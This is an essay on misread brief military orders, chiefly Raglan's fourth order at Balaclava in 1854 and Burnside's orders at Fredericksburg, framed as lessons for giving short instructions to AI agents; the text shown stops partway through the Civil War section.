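# Misread terse orders in military history, and what they suggest about instructing AI agents

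## How a short order depends on what it leaves out

Military orders given in action, whether spoken, written or signalled, tend to be short. They name something to do but leave out much of what the subordinate needs to know to do it, such as which object is meant, where, why, how far and how soon. A terse order works because the receiver fills in the rest, and the fuller instruction he acts on is his expansion of the order. Nobody notices the omissions when the expansion matches what the sender meant, but when it does not, a brigade may charge the wrong guns or two battleships may collide in calm water.

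Well-documented failures of this kind range from the Crimea in 1854 to the Black Sea in 2022. Brief instructions to AI agents also depend on what they leave unstated. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task through a series of actions, rather than only answering in text.

### Why commanders are brief

Commanders keep orders short to save time, because the situation changes while they write and while a messenger rides. A shouted order also has to carry over gunfire, and signal flags can convey only what the signal book provides.

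Delay in transit is another reason to leave detail out of an order. The US Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) quotes the service's 1905 field regulations, under which an order should cover whatever the subordinate has no authority to decide for himself and leave out the rest. When an order would take long to arrive, officers were to avoid detail, stress the object and leave the means open. German writers of the period reasoned similarly. In a 1907 essay on the art of command, available in English in Tactical Notebook's *Commander's Intent*, Clemens Spohn advised commanders to issue each order as if a messenger carrying a correction would never get through.

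The details of an order go out of date sooner than its purpose. Spohn's example, in a later instalment of the Tactical Notebook translation, is a battalion ordered to occupy a hill and protect its regiment's left flank. Once the regiment moves on, the battalion can't both hold the hill and cover the flank. An order only to cover the flank would have remained valid. The German infantry regulations that the essay quotes also put a brief verbal order first, to set the troops moving, and let further directions follow. This leaves the troops with only the brief order to go on if the further directions never arrive.

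A short order also depends on trust. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, held that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and soon has more than he can do. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* describes him at the staff war games of 1858, appalled by how much paper officers used to produce orders and how detailed the orders were. The US Army keeps the principle in its modern doctrine and tells commanders never to repeat in a mission order what standing procedures already cover or what the force commonly understands. Commanders leave these things out deliberately because the receiver's training is supposed to have covered them.

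Under military doctrine, even a short order should include the sender's intent, meaning the result he wants and why he wants it. Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, let others write his operation orders but himself drafted the statement of intention, which was usually the shortest paragraph.

An exchange of 1864 shows the method working well. On 4 April Ulysses Grant, who commanded the Union armies in the American Civil War, wrote to tell his subordinate William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and push as far as he could into the enemy's interior, damaging its war resources. Grant did not set a plan of campaign but asked Sherman to submit one. Sherman replied on 10 April, restating the aim in his own words and adding that he would therefore keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel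 Banks, another Union general. Grant could then compare Sherman's interpretation with his own intent before anybody marched. They had weeks to do this, though, and a commander in the middle of a battle may have only minutes.

Most short orders probably succeed without any such exchange. People who have worked together for a while use fewer and fewer words with each other and still pick out the right object. Historians record the disasters and leave out the many brief orders that worked on the same day, so we can't tell from their accounts how often short orders fail.

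### What the receiver supplies

Suppose Ruth, who owns a café, phones Sam, one of her waiters, and says, "Bring the back tables in, it's going to rain." If Sam understands her, he knows to go now, before the rain starts, and to fold the six wooden tables in the courtyard and stack them in the storeroom. He knows that the point is to keep the wood dry, so the metal tables can stay out, and that he shouldn't turn away customers who are still eating. Ruth said almost none of this. Sam supplied the referent (the particular tables she meant), the destination, the purpose, the limits on how he may achieve it, and the urgency.

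The philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988) gave the classic account of how a listener gets from words to what a speaker means. In an example repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), a driver remarks that he is low on petrol and a bystander replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be pointless if she thought the station was shut, so the driver infers that she believes it is open, though she has not said so. He can infer this because he assumes that she is contributing to a purpose they share. Grice called this assumption the Cooperative Principle. Davies (2000) warns that readers confuse this technical term with ordinary helpfulness, whereas Grice was concerned with the rationality of what people do. Grice's maxims for speakers can also conflict. The course handout *Grice's System* lists "Avoid ambiguity" just above "Be brief", and a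 commander in a hurry will often be brief at the expense of clarity.

Such inferences draw on what the psychologist Herbert Clark calls common ground, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as the knowledge, beliefs, perceptions and assumptions that a set of people believe they share. For a fact to be common ground between two people, each must know it and believe that the other knows it and is counting on it. Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, imagine Anne mentioning to Pierre a man from the day before. Pierre may have met many people that day, but he can rule out those Anne does not know about. Some psychologists doubt that people consult common ground so carefully. They propose a simpler theory, in which each person relies mostly on his own knowledge and communication succeeds when both happen to know the same things. If they are right,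 a run of successful short orders is weaker evidence of real agreement than it looks.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, common ground can be communal or personal. Members of a profession or culture share communal common ground even if they have never met, while particular people build personal common ground through shared experiences. Two officers from the same staff college already have communal common ground when they are introduced, and they build personal common ground by riding over the same terrain together. Chatbots, which have no biography, can form only limited personal common ground with their users, according to the same encyclopedia. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tries to measure how far people and AI systems form common ground.

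### Three gaps

Common ground can be missing in three places that matter for orders.

A vocabulary gap occurs when the sender and receiver understand a word or signal differently. People share vocabulary with the groups they belong to. Doctors know "myocardial", San Franciscans know the names of their hills, and a regiment or fleet has its own terms. The danger is greatest when an ordinary word has a special meaning in one service but not in another, because the receiver sees no reason to look it up.

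A viewpoint gap arises when people see the ground from different positions. A person's position determines both what he can see and what "left", "front" or "over there" means to him. Linguists call such expressions deictic, meaning that what they refer to depends on who uses them and where. Someone who says "over there" has to point, which is impossible in a written order.

The third gap is between people's pictures of the situation, meaning what each person believes about where the forces are, what is happening and which orders have already gone out. The US Army calls shared understanding "perishable" and accepts that commanders at each level will understand a situation slightly differently. A sender's picture can also contain a false premise, something untrue that his order takes for granted.

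One order can have all three gaps at once. Suppose it is Sam's first week at the café. The staff call the wooden tables "the back tables" wherever they stand, but Sam does not know this and takes "back" as a direction. Ruth pictures the café from the street, with the courtyard at the back, but Sam has spent the week in the kitchen, which opens on the courtyard, so he thinks of the street side as the back. Ruth also does not know that a colleague carried the wooden tables in an hour ago. Sam therefore goes out to the pavement, moves three couples with their coffee, and drags in the metal tables.

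Teaching Sam the name would not have been enough, since he would then have looked for wooden tables that were already indoors. If he had found none, he might have telephoned. But he might also have reasoned, as Grice's listener does, that Ruth must have meant something, and settled on the nearest tables that made sense of her words. Short orders are possible because receivers look for a sensible meaning, but the same habit leads a loyal receiver to find an object for an order that has none. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, Freestone attributes the general difficulty to how much the meaning of human language depends on context, and argues that military protocols reduce the resulting ambiguity without eliminating it.

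### Misreading, and what resembles it

A disaster can follow an order that nobody misread. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) distinguishes four states a listener may be in after somebody speaks: he didn't notice that anyone spoke, he noticed but didn't hear the words correctly, he heard the words correctly but didn't understand what the speaker meant, or he understood. An order is misread, in the strict sense, when the receiver has the correct words but misunderstands what they mean.

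Sam's tables can get wet in several other ways. If his telephone was off, he never received the order. If he moved the right tables to the storeroom, as Ruth intended, and the storeroom flooded, he understood the order but it was a bad one. If he thought Ruth fussed too much and left the tables out, he disobeyed. A passer-by who sees the wet tables cannot tell which of these happened, and historians often can't tell either. The difference matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Plainer wording helps against misreading, but it doesn't help when a messenger gets lost, and it makes a bad order easier to carry out.

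In real cases, a misread order can be hard to distinguish from other failures. Many orders pass through a relay, a person, signal system or AI agent that passes the order on and may change or add to the sender's words. A receiver may also suspect that the words do not express what the sender wants and follow them to the letter anyway; critics accused a Union general of this after Chickamauga in 1863. An order that leaves room for judgement also makes disobedience hard to prove, which is one reason historians still argue over whether George Custer disobeyed his instructions before the Little Bighorn in 1876.

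The Charge of the Light Brigade is disputed on this point. According to History Revealed's *The Charge of the Light Brigade*, Captain Louis Nolan, who carried the order, probably added the word "attack" on his own authority. The charge is usually blamed on confusion, but in Douglas Austin's account the cavalry commanders had also refused an earlier verbal order to retake the same guns. Testimony in such disputes needs care because, after a disaster, the sender has a motive to say that his order was clear, and the receiver to say that he did what the words required. Nolan could not give his own account because a shell killed him at the start of the charge.

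### Questions to put to each case

To classify a case, it helps to ask what the words were, what each party could see and know, what the receiver took the words to mean, whether he could have asked for clarification, and what he would have lost by asking.

The first thing to establish about a misread order is its exact wording, because later accounts tend to quote the order in the form that supports a verdict, and because the messenger may have said something different from the written text. The next is what each party could see and know when the order was given, since a map drawn afterwards shows an overall view that nobody had at the time. The receiver's actions are usually better evidence of how he understood the order than his memoirs, but they are not conclusive, because he may have understood it correctly and acted out of spite.

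Whether he could have asked depends largely on the medium. Clark and Brennan compare media by eight things they may allow. Two people talking face to face share their surroundings, can point, and can interrupt at the first sign of trouble. The speaker learns whether he has been understood from what the other person says or does next, and he can correct a misunderstanding at once. A letter, or a written order sent by courier, allows only two of the eight: the writer can revise it before sending, and the reader can reread it. A commander who sends a written order may not learn that it was misread until the attack has begun.

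Asking also takes effort, and Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep the joint effort of reaching an understanding as low as they can. A question takes a second or two between people in a room, but by courier it takes as long as the ride there and back, and the chance that prompted the order may disappear in that time. In an army, a superior may also hear a question as reluctance or even cowardice.

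The form of the check matters too. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70 per cent of the time. Soldiers and pilots call this a read-back, and it lets the sender catch errors of transmission. It would not have helped Sam, who could have repeated "the back tables" correctly. To check what a phrase refers to, people in conversation describe the thing in different words, as when one speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park and the other asks whether that is Joe Wright. The military counterpart is the back-brief, in which the receiver tells the sender how he understands the order and what he plans to do. Sherman's letter of 10 April was in substance a back-brief, and Grant had asked for it. The request matters because a receiver who has confidently misread an order sees no reason to ask a question himself.

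## The order that sent the Light Brigade down the wrong valley, 1854

In the autumn of 1854 Britain and France were besieging Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in the Crimea, and the British got their supplies through the port of Balaclava. On 25 October a Russian force attacked the port's outer defences. That morning Lord Raglan, who commanded the British army, sent four orders to Lord Lucan, who commanded its cavalry. After the fourth, Lucan sent the Light Brigade, roughly 670 horsemen under Lord Cardigan, down a valley with Russian guns at the far end and on both sides.

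The government recalled Lucan early in 1855, and in March he defended himself in the House of Lords. He read out three of the four orders and paraphrased the other in a speech printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, under the title *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*. We can therefore be fairly sure of the orders' wording, but much less sure of what the officers meant and understood.

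### What Raglan and Lucan could see

A low ridge, the Causeway Heights, divides the plain north of Balaclava into two valleys that run roughly east and west. The allies had built a row of redoubts (small earth forts) along the heights, and Turkish troops held them with British guns. The Fedioukine Hills form the northern side of the North Valley. Both valleys end in the west at the Sapouné Ridge, where Raglan and his staff stood.

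At dawn the Russians took the four easternmost redoubts and nine British guns. They later fell back to the three easternmost. Hibbert's *The Destruction of Lord Raglan* (1961) lists the Russian guns in position by late morning: twelve across the far end of the North Valley with cavalry behind them, fourteen on the Fedioukine Hills, and thirty-two on the Causeway Heights alongside eleven battalions of infantry. Raglan could see all of this from about six hundred feet above the plain.

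According to Hibbert, mounds and ridges hid the redoubts from Lucan, and the only guns he could see were at the far end of the valley. Hibbert thinks this was partly Lucan's fault, since he had done nothing all morning to find out what lay beyond the high ground. Cardigan told the Lords that he and his brigade had clearly seen the Russian cavalry behind the far battery for at least twenty minutes.

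### The first three orders

The first order read: "Cavalry to take ground to left of second line of redoubts occupied by Turks." Lucan had just posted his men facing east, where he thought they could strike the flank of any Russian force marching on Balaclava, and he moved them with regret.

The redoubts ran from east to west, so "left" could mean the northern side of the line, as seen looking east towards the enemy from the Sapouné Ridge, or its western end, as seen looking north from Balaclava. Lucan massed the cavalry at the western mouth of the North Valley, facing north, which is more or less to the left from both viewpoints. This may be why nobody quarrelled over the word afterwards, though later field regulations preferred compass points. The rest of the description was also flawed, because the Turks had occupied only one line of redoubts and, by Lucan's account, had already abandoned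 it when the order reached him.

Lucan reported the second order only in paraphrase. Eight squadrons of heavy dragoons were to move towards Balaclava to support the Turks, who seemed to be wavering. This order named the troops, the destination and the purpose. Before the dragoons arrived, Russian cavalry came over the hill, and Lucan wheeled the leading squadrons into line and ordered them to charge. By his count, about 700 men routed at least 3,500. He had interrupted the movement Raglan ordered so that he could meet a threat Raglan had not mentioned, and nobody blamed him. This is hard to reconcile with his later claim that an order from Raglan left him no choice.

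The third order told the cavalry to advance and "take advantage of any opportunity to recover the heights." Infantry would support them. The punctuation of the next few words was later disputed. The original, which Lucan held up for the Lords to inspect, read "which have been ordered. Advance on two fronts." The full stop and capital A mean that the infantry have been ordered up and the cavalry are to advance on two fronts. Raglan quoted the order differently in his despatch of 16 December 1854, which Hansard also prints. In his version, the infantry "has been ordered to advance on Two Fronts", and the cavalry have no instruction about fronts.

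Lucan described the difference as a missing full stop and a small letter, but Raglan's copy also has an extra "to", which joins two sentences into one that reads naturally. Lucan accused nobody of tampering and admitted the mistake might have been in the copy he had supplied. His movements match the text he read out. He placed his cavalry partly in the valley and partly on the ridge, and waited between the two brigades.

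Neither version makes clear when the cavalry should have advanced. A commander told that infantry will support him could advance at once and expect them to follow, or wait for them to arrive. Lucan waited for thirty to forty minutes, but Raglan had meant the cavalry to lead. Lucan later wrote that the cavalry had formed up to support the infantry. Raglan complained that Lucan must have read the order "with very little Attention", because under it the infantry was to support the cavalry.

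He had reasons for waiting. He told the Lords that there were no Russians on the heights west of the third redoubt, so recovering the heights could only mean retaking forts. He did not believe that Raglan wanted horsemen to storm a fort, and supposed that the infantry would assault it while the cavalry cut off the garrison's retreat. He also claimed that neither of the two infantry commanders had orders to support him. But Hibbert says that one of them, Sir George Cathcart, had orders to recapture the redoubts and declined to move his division even after the Russians had left most of them.

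### The fourth order, phrase by phrase

General Richard Airey, the army's quartermaster-general, wrote the fourth order and gave it to his aide-de-camp, Captain Louis Nolan, to deliver. A London museum exhibited the original in the 1930s. A newspaper report preserved in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, criticises Airey's "semi-illegible pencil scrawl" and says he had not bothered to specify the guns.

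Raglan wished the cavalry to advance rapidly "to the front", which can mean either the direction the troops are facing or wherever the enemy is. Raglan, looking down from the ridge, could have had in mind an advance along the Causeway Heights, but the Light Brigade was facing down the North Valley. The two routes began in nearly the same direction, and Hibbert reports that when the brigade set off, Raglan and his staff did not at first realise anything was wrong. They expected it to swing right, up onto the heights, as it gathered speed.

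The cavalry were then to "follow the enemy". Henry Berkeley, a member of Parliament who asked the Commons to request a court-martial for Lucan, thought this phrase made the order perfectly clear. According to Hansard, he argued that it was impossible to follow a man who did not run away, so Raglan must have meant the cavalry to harass a beaten force as it retreated. The Russians in the valley, however, stood facing the British in a strong position. Berkeley also cited the permission to take horse artillery. He said a few six-pounders could protect light cavalry during a pursuit, but it was absurd to send them against the whole of the Russian artillery.

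Lord Elcho, a relative of Lucan's, replied that they had heard much about what the order did not mean, but that no one had yet tried to say what it did mean. His reply was partly fair. Berkeley had good reason to say that the battery in the valley was the wrong objective, but Lucan could not tell from the word "follow" where to find the right one. Berkeley also conceded that the need for the movement had passed by the time Lucan acted. His argument better supports the view that Lucan should have stopped and asked.

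The order then stated its object, to "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". The word "try" suggests that Raglan would accept failure, and he insisted afterwards that he had never called for an attack at all hazards. Lucan asked the Lords what else the words could mean, and whether the cavalry were to advance under fire, reach the enemy and then "halt with our hands in our pockets".

Lucan and Raglan also disagreed about the remark that French cavalry were on Lucan's left. Lucan took it to mean that the French were part of a combined movement, and felt he could not leave them to fight alone. Raglan thought he had told Lucan about troops he could ask for help, and blamed him for not asking. Lucan answered that the French were out of his sight behind a ridge, nearer to Raglan than to him, and that he would have needed at least a quarter of an hour to reach them.

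The order ended with the word "Immediate". This referred to the start of the movement, but it also limited Lucan's time to think about the order. He said it left him no opportunity to send to Raglan for further instructions.

### Which guns?

There were several sets of guns on the field that morning that Raglan's phrase could have meant.

| Possible meaning | What Lucan would have had to do | How well the words fit |
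|---|---|---|
| British guns in the first three redoubts | Turn right and attack up the Causeway Heights, against infantry and artillery | Well, if the Russians were removing them, but Lucan could not see them |
| The same guns, already on their way to the Russian rear | Ride down the valley and overtake the gun teams | Very well, but Lucan later said that none had moved |
| The Russian battery across the end of the North Valley | Charge for about a mile with enemy guns on both flanks | Badly: nobody was carrying it away. It was, however, in front and in sight |
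| Russian guns on the Fedioukine Hills | Turn left and climb | Badly, and nobody in the 1855 debates proposed it |

Historians generally agree that Raglan meant the captured British guns in the redoubts. He never quite says so in his despatch of December 1854. He comes closest when he describes the fourth order as connected with a repetition of the third, whose object was the heights. He complains that Lucan thought he had to attack whatever the risk, not that Lucan attacked the wrong guns. Even Lord George Paget, who commanded the second line of the charge, wrote "if it be correct" before discussing the heights as Raglan's real object. In *The Light Cavalry Brigade in the Crimea* (1881), Paget adds that the ground there was broken and uneven, so cavalry would have fought at a great disadvantage. He thought the brigade could have carried out Raglan's intention only by starting down the valley,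 as it did, and then wheeling right against the batteries on the heights.

Lucan maintained that the order had no real object. He said that Raglan and half a dozen other people had mistakenly "fancied" that the Russians were removing the guns from the redoubts, when in fact "the guns were not moved at all that day". If he was right, there were no departing guns for him to find.

Historians differ on whether the Russians were already removing the guns. The National Army Museum's *In Their Own Words* says Raglan saw them hauling the guns away. *History Revealed* says he saw them bring up horses and lasso tackle, and assumed they were about to take the guns. Douglas Austin also describes preparations for removal. Berkeley, though he was attacking Lucan, told the Commons only that Raglan "imagined" an attempt to carry the guns off. Most likely, the Russians were preparing to move the guns but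 had not yet done so. In that case, Lucan could have been right that no gun moved, and Raglan would still have had good reason to hurry.

The situation also changed while the order was on its way. Raglan wrote in his first report that he had told Lucan to follow the retreating enemy, but that the Russians had by then had time to re-form on their own ground. By that account, they were no longer retreating when the cavalry moved.

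### Captain Nolan's answer

According to Hibbert, Raglan chose Nolan because he was a superb horseman. Aides with earlier orders had ridden down from the ridge carefully, but Nolan rode straight down the steepest part. He had also written a well-known book on cavalry tactics and despised Lucan's caution. The National Army Museum reports that in his journal he accused Lucan of failing to attack at the Alma, the first battle of the campaign, despite repeated orders.

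Lucan is the main source for the conversation that followed. In a letter to Raglan dated 30 November 1854, five weeks after the battle and printed in Hansard, he wrote that he had read the order carefully, hesitated, and pointed out that such an attack would be useless and dangerous. Nolan replied, in a most authoritative tone, that Raglan's orders were for the cavalry to attack immediately. Lucan asked where, and to do what, since neither enemy nor guns were in sight. Nolan pointed to the further end of the valley and said, "There, my Lord, is your enemy; there are your guns."

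Raglan seized on the question as an admission that Lucan did not know where the enemy was. In March Lucan gave the Lords a fuller version, in which he had exclaimed, "Attack what, and where? What guns are we to recover?" He explained that he had known the order was absurd and that his tone showed it. This answers Raglan's charge of ignorance but somewhat weakens Lucan's own case. If the question was a protest, Lucan may never have asked in earnest which guns Raglan meant, and Nolan may not have realised that Lucan needed to know.

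The word "recover" also suggests that Lucan knew he was looking for captured British guns. He told the Lords that Nolan had pointed in the direction the Russians would have taken them. Nolan may therefore have been pointing after guns he believed were being taken away, towards the redoubts, or at nothing in particular. Hibbert calls the gesture one "more of rage than of indication".

Lucan passed the order to Cardigan by word of mouth and did not show him the paper. In his letter, Lucan says he told Cardigan to advance, but Cardigan told the Lords that Lucan had ordered him to attack the battery in the valley. The written order contained neither "attack" nor "battery". Cardigan pointed out the Russian guns and riflemen on both sides, and Lucan answered that he could not help it, because these were Raglan's positive orders. Cardigan had in effect given Lucan an accurate back-brief, but Lucan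 already shared his objections and could not tell him what Raglan wanted.

Nolan got permission to ride with the brigade. Soon after it moved off, he galloped across its front, waving his sword and shouting, and a shell splinter killed him. To Hibbert, he seemed to be trying to warn the brigade that it was going the wrong way. Cardigan thought he was trying to lead the charge. The National Army Museum says he may have acted out of excitement or in a desperate effort to correct the mistake, and that we will probably never know.

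### Why an aide's words carried weight

Lucan's defence depended on Nolan's position as much as on the written order. Under the Queen's Regulations, officers had to obey an order brought by an aide-de-camp "with the same readiness as if delivered personally" by his general. Lucan asked why generals chose educated officers for the work if a trooper could carry a message just as well. He also said that Airey first gave Nolan the instructions verbally, then called him back as he was turning his horse to leave and wrote them down. Nolan might therefore have known things that were not on the paper.

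Lord Hardinge, the army's commander-in-chief at home, replied that Lucan should have obeyed the written order and ignored Nolan. The Duke of Richmond accepted that an officer must obey an aide, but asked what use a written order was if the verbal one prevailed. He gave the example of General Craufurd, who commanded the Light Division in the Peninsular War. When an aide brought Craufurd a written order and added advice about when and where to attack, Craufurd told him to keep his opinion until he was asked for it.

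The regulation, as Lucan read it out, concerned the delivery of orders. An aide who repeats his general's words is delivering an order, but when he answers a question about what they mean, he may only be guessing. Lucan could not tell which Nolan was doing. The regulation also required aides to use "the plainest terms", and "there are your guns" hardly met that standard.

Elcho reminded the Commons that going back to the commander was also dangerous. At the battle of Minden in 1759, Lord George Sackville, who commanded the British cavalry, received orders from two aides that seemed to him to conflict. He rode to Prince Ferdinand, the allied commander, to clear the matter up. A court-martial later found him guilty of disobedience. Elcho complained that critics now blamed Lucan for not going back to his commander, even though Sackville had lost his career for doing so.

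According to notes that Lucan added to the published version of his speech, he had asked after the Alma for freedom to act on his own responsibility, and Raglan had not replied. He had also warned Airey that if he received orders fit for a subaltern, a junior officer, he would carry them out as a subaltern would. Lucan wrote these notes after his disgrace, but if they are accurate, he had told headquarters weeks earlier how he would treat a peremptory order.

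Lucan also knew that Raglan had the better view. He wrote in his letter that he obeyed partly because the order came from a height overlooking all the batteries and the whole enemy position, and he could hardly set his own judgement above it. Raglan's view would have helped if he had described what Lucan could not see. Instead, it encouraged Lucan to assume there was a good reason for an order that looked senseless from the plain.

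### The charge and its cost

The brigade rode for about a mile under fire from three sides, reached the battery and drove the gunners from their guns, but could not hold the position. French cavalry cleared the guns from the Fedioukine Hills, so the survivors faced less fire on the way back. Lucan had started forward with the Heavy Brigade but halted it because he did not want to lose it as well.

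Nobody knows exactly how many men took part. Cardigan spoke of 670. The modern historian Mark Adkin counts 668 and his fellow historian Terry Brighton at least 666, while the National Army Museum gives 673 and History Revealed about 676.

The casualty figures vary more, partly because people counted different things. The National Army Museum puts killed, wounded and captured together at 260. IBTimes UK's *Errant junior officer to blame for disastrous Charge of the Light Brigade* lists 107 killed, 187 wounded and 50 captured, a total of 344. Berkeley told the Commons that 300 soldiers had been slain, but the Cardigan speech he quoted gave about 300 killed and wounded. Hibbert writes that fewer than 200 men returned. That is close to the 193 mounted men Cardigan said he counted after the charge, in an account preserved in Papers Past. A count of mounted men leaves out everyone who came back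 on foot, and the brigade had lost several hundred horses. Probably a little over a hundred men died.

### Whether the fourth order continued the third

Raglan's case against Lucan was that the fourth order followed from the third. He had told the cavalry to recover the heights, and he sent Nolan because he saw no sign that they were doing so. Raglan said Lucan had missed the connection because of his "Inattention to the First Order". Raglan added that Airey's note did not contain the word "attack".

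There are good reasons to read the two orders together. Both came from Raglan over Airey's signature, within forty minutes of each other, and nothing had cancelled the earlier one. A reader who still has the heights in mind will look for the guns there. According to the unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, Raglan undoubtedly meant Lucan to read them together and to move on the redoubts without waiting for the missing infantry.

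Lucan called the fourth order a fresh one and challenged anyone to find the least connection between it and the third. The wording supports him, since the fourth order doesn't mention the heights, the infantry or the earlier instruction. That morning he had been ordered to move to a new position, then to send most of his heavy cavalry back towards Balaclava, so he had some reason to treat each message as separate from the last. He also pointed out that Raglan didn't mention a connection when they met that evening, and neither did Airey when he came to Lucan's tent two days later. According to Lucan, Raglan told him on the evening of the battle that, as a lieutenant-general, he should have used his discretion and not made the charge.

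Lord Derby, speaking in the Lords, thought Lucan could not have escaped censure, because Raglan had blamed him both for using his discretion over the third order instead of carrying it out and for treating the fourth as binding instead of using his discretion. The Duke of Newcastle, the former war minister, objected that Raglan had not charged Lucan with disobeying the third order, but had only explained why he sent a fourth.

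Reading the two orders together would have sent Lucan towards the right guns, but he would still have had to decide whether the promise of infantry support still held and whether cavalry alone should attack fortified positions. Raglan probably did intend the orders to go together, but only he could be sure of it, and a few words such as "on the heights, as already ordered" would have told Lucan. A receiver should read a new order together with the previous one when they have the same objective and nothing has cancelled the first. The sender can't count on the receiver to do this, especially if he has changed his instructions several times that day.

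### Where historians put the blame

In Hibbert's account, Lucan had no idea what Raglan wanted and settled on the guns in the valley because they were the only ones he could see. Brighton, in *Hell Riders*, writes that historians have generally blamed Nolan for pointing at the wrong guns, and that some have recently suggested he did it on purpose. Brighton himself faults Raglan, Nolan and Lucan, but Lucan most of all.

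Austin defends Nolan and considers Raglan the main cause of the disaster. In his account, Raglan insisted on recovering the guns against the advice of General Canrobert, the French commander, and Airey gave Nolan verbal instructions as well as the note. Nolan delivered both, and Lucan did not ask for more. When the brigade went straight down the valley, Nolan tried to turn it south towards the redoubts.

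How much blame Nolan deserves depends largely on whether he or Raglan introduced the word "attack". According to Weapons and Warfare, Raglan called after Nolan as he left the ridge, "Tell Lord Lucan the cavalry is to attack immediately." If Raglan did say this, Nolan repeated him almost word for word, and Raglan's point about Airey's note was misleading, though true of the written text. However, IBTimes UK reports that a letter was found in the British Library in which Lieutenant Frederick Maxse, who served on Raglan's staff, accuses Nolan of exaggerating the order. Maxse was well placed to know what was said on the ridge, but he also had reason to defend Raglan. Even if Nolan relayed the word accurately, he may still deserve some blame, because he could have pointed at the wrong guns.

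Paget, who had ridden in the charge, faulted Airey for choosing a reckless messenger whom Lucan had reason to dislike. He believed that headquarters had first chosen another aide, Captain Calthorpe, who was more likely to know Raglan's mind. He also criticised the government for putting Cardigan under Lucan, his brother-in-law, when everyone knew the two were on bad terms. Paget doubted that Nolan had received any verbal instructions, although Lucan said Airey had told him that Nolan had.

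Paget wrote out the speech he thought Lucan should have made. In it, Lucan tells Nolan to calm himself, reminds him that Nolan has just come from the heights and must have had the better view, and asks, "Which, do you believe, are the guns that I am ordered to attack?" Paget was sure that such a question would have saved the brigade, and it would have taken less time than the quarrel.

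## Fredericksburg, Gettysburg and Chickamauga, 1862 to 1863

In three disputed episodes of the American Civil War, generals had to work out how much force to use, how much risk their commander would accept, or what to do when they could not carry out both halves of an order. Each could identify the hill or division that his order named, whereas Lucan never found out which guns Raglan meant. Most of the texts are in the Official Records, the collection of orders and reports that the US War Department published between 1880 and 1901.

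Donald Jermann, a retired naval officer, includes all three battles in a 2012 book on Civil War orders that went wrong. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, he finds that most of the faulty orders were imprecise, often because the commander did not state his intent, his objective or how urgent the order was. In others the commander left too much to his subordinates, which Jermann considers a particular failing of Confederate generals. The reviewer finds it odd that Jermann does not explain what the armies of the time required of an order, or how officers learned to write one.

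### Franklin at Fredericksburg

In December 1862 General Ambrose Burnside led the Union's Army of the Potomac across the Rappahannock River at Fredericksburg, Virginia. Robert E. Lee's Confederate army held the ridge behind the town. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Battle of Fredericksburg*, the plan was for William Franklin, on the Union left, to either crush the Confederate right or draw Lee's troops towards it. Edwin Sumner, on the Union right, could then attack the weakened Confederate line on the heights above the town.

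Burnside and Franklin discussed the attack on the evening of 12 December, and Franklin later said he had expected to make an all-out assault. According to The Civil War Monitor's *Failure at Fredericksburg*, he waited all night for written orders and did not feel free to form his attack columns without them. At midnight he sent an officer to ask about the delay, but the officer brought back only spoken assurances. The order, marked 5.55, reached him at 7.30 in the morning.

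In the order, transcribed in *December 13, 1862 (Saturday)* (2012), Burnside told Franklin to keep his whole command "in position for a rapid movement down the old Richmond road". Franklin was also to send out at once "a division at least" to seize, "if possible", a height near the home of a Captain Hamilton, and to keep that division well supported and its line of retreat open. Burnside hoped that holding this height, along with those Sumner was to seize, would force the enemy off the ridge.

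Franklin concluded that Burnside had changed his mind and now wanted only a limited operation. In a reply to the committee that later blamed him, in *Series I Volume LI-I Serial 107* of the Official Records, he called the operation an armed observation to locate the enemy. The order's wording gave him some grounds for this. Generals do not usually describe a main attack as one division with a safe way back, and Franklin could not commit his whole command while keeping it ready to march elsewhere.

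But "at least" sets a minimum, and Franklin treated that minimum as the size of the attack. Five minutes after the order to Franklin, Burnside's chief of staff sent Sumner a similar one, telling him to push forward "a division or more" and keep its line of retreat open. Burnside then sent in one division after another on Sumner's side of the field until dark. In both orders he seems to have meant the size of the first force to go in, with more to follow, but he did not tell Franklin so.

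NPS History's *The Battle of Fredericksburg* suggests a way to reconcile the two instructions. Burnside apparently wanted one division to surprise the Confederate guns on the height under cover of the morning fog, and the rest of Franklin's command to advance after the fog cleared. The last lines of the order support this reading, because they told Franklin to be ready to move his whole command as soon as the fog lifted. Those lines did not specify whether he should wait for the height to fall, or what to do if the first division failed.

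Franklin asked no questions, even though the order contradicted what he thought he had agreed the night before. He could easily have asked, because James Hardie, the staff officer who brought the order, stayed with him all day to telegraph reports to Burnside. Burnside could also have noticed the difference, since Hardie reported in his first dispatch, at 7.40, that George Meade's division was to make the movement. An experienced reader might have asked what the other divisions would do.

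Meade had about 6,500 riflemen. Franklin sent him off the main road too early, beside the Smithfield plantation instead of below it, so he marched straight at Stonewall Jackson's 39,000 men. By luck he hit a marshy 600-yard gap in their line and broke through. NPS History counts more than 40,000 Union soldiers within a mile of Meade's fight, but fewer than 2,000 of them gave him any practical help. He lost more than a quarter of his division and had to retreat.

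Burnside wrote in his report (*Series I Volume XXI- Serial 31*) that he held Sumner back until after eleven, hoping that Franklin's attack would weaken the enemy in front of Sumner. At about 12.30 an aide told Burnside how few of Franklin's men were fighting, which surprised and annoyed him. He sent a second aide to order an advance, and when Franklin replied that it was impossible, Burnside answered that Franklin must advance. At about 1.30 he sent a third aide to request "a vigorous attack with his whole force".

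Franklin denied that Burnside had ordered a main attack. He cited a 2.25 telegram that "so far modified" the morning's instructions as to require an advance on the heights in front of him. This weakens Burnside's account, because an order for a main attack would already have required an advance. At 2.40 Franklin reported that all his troops on the left were in action and that he could not move forward. NPS History says he promised to do his best but left most of his force idle.

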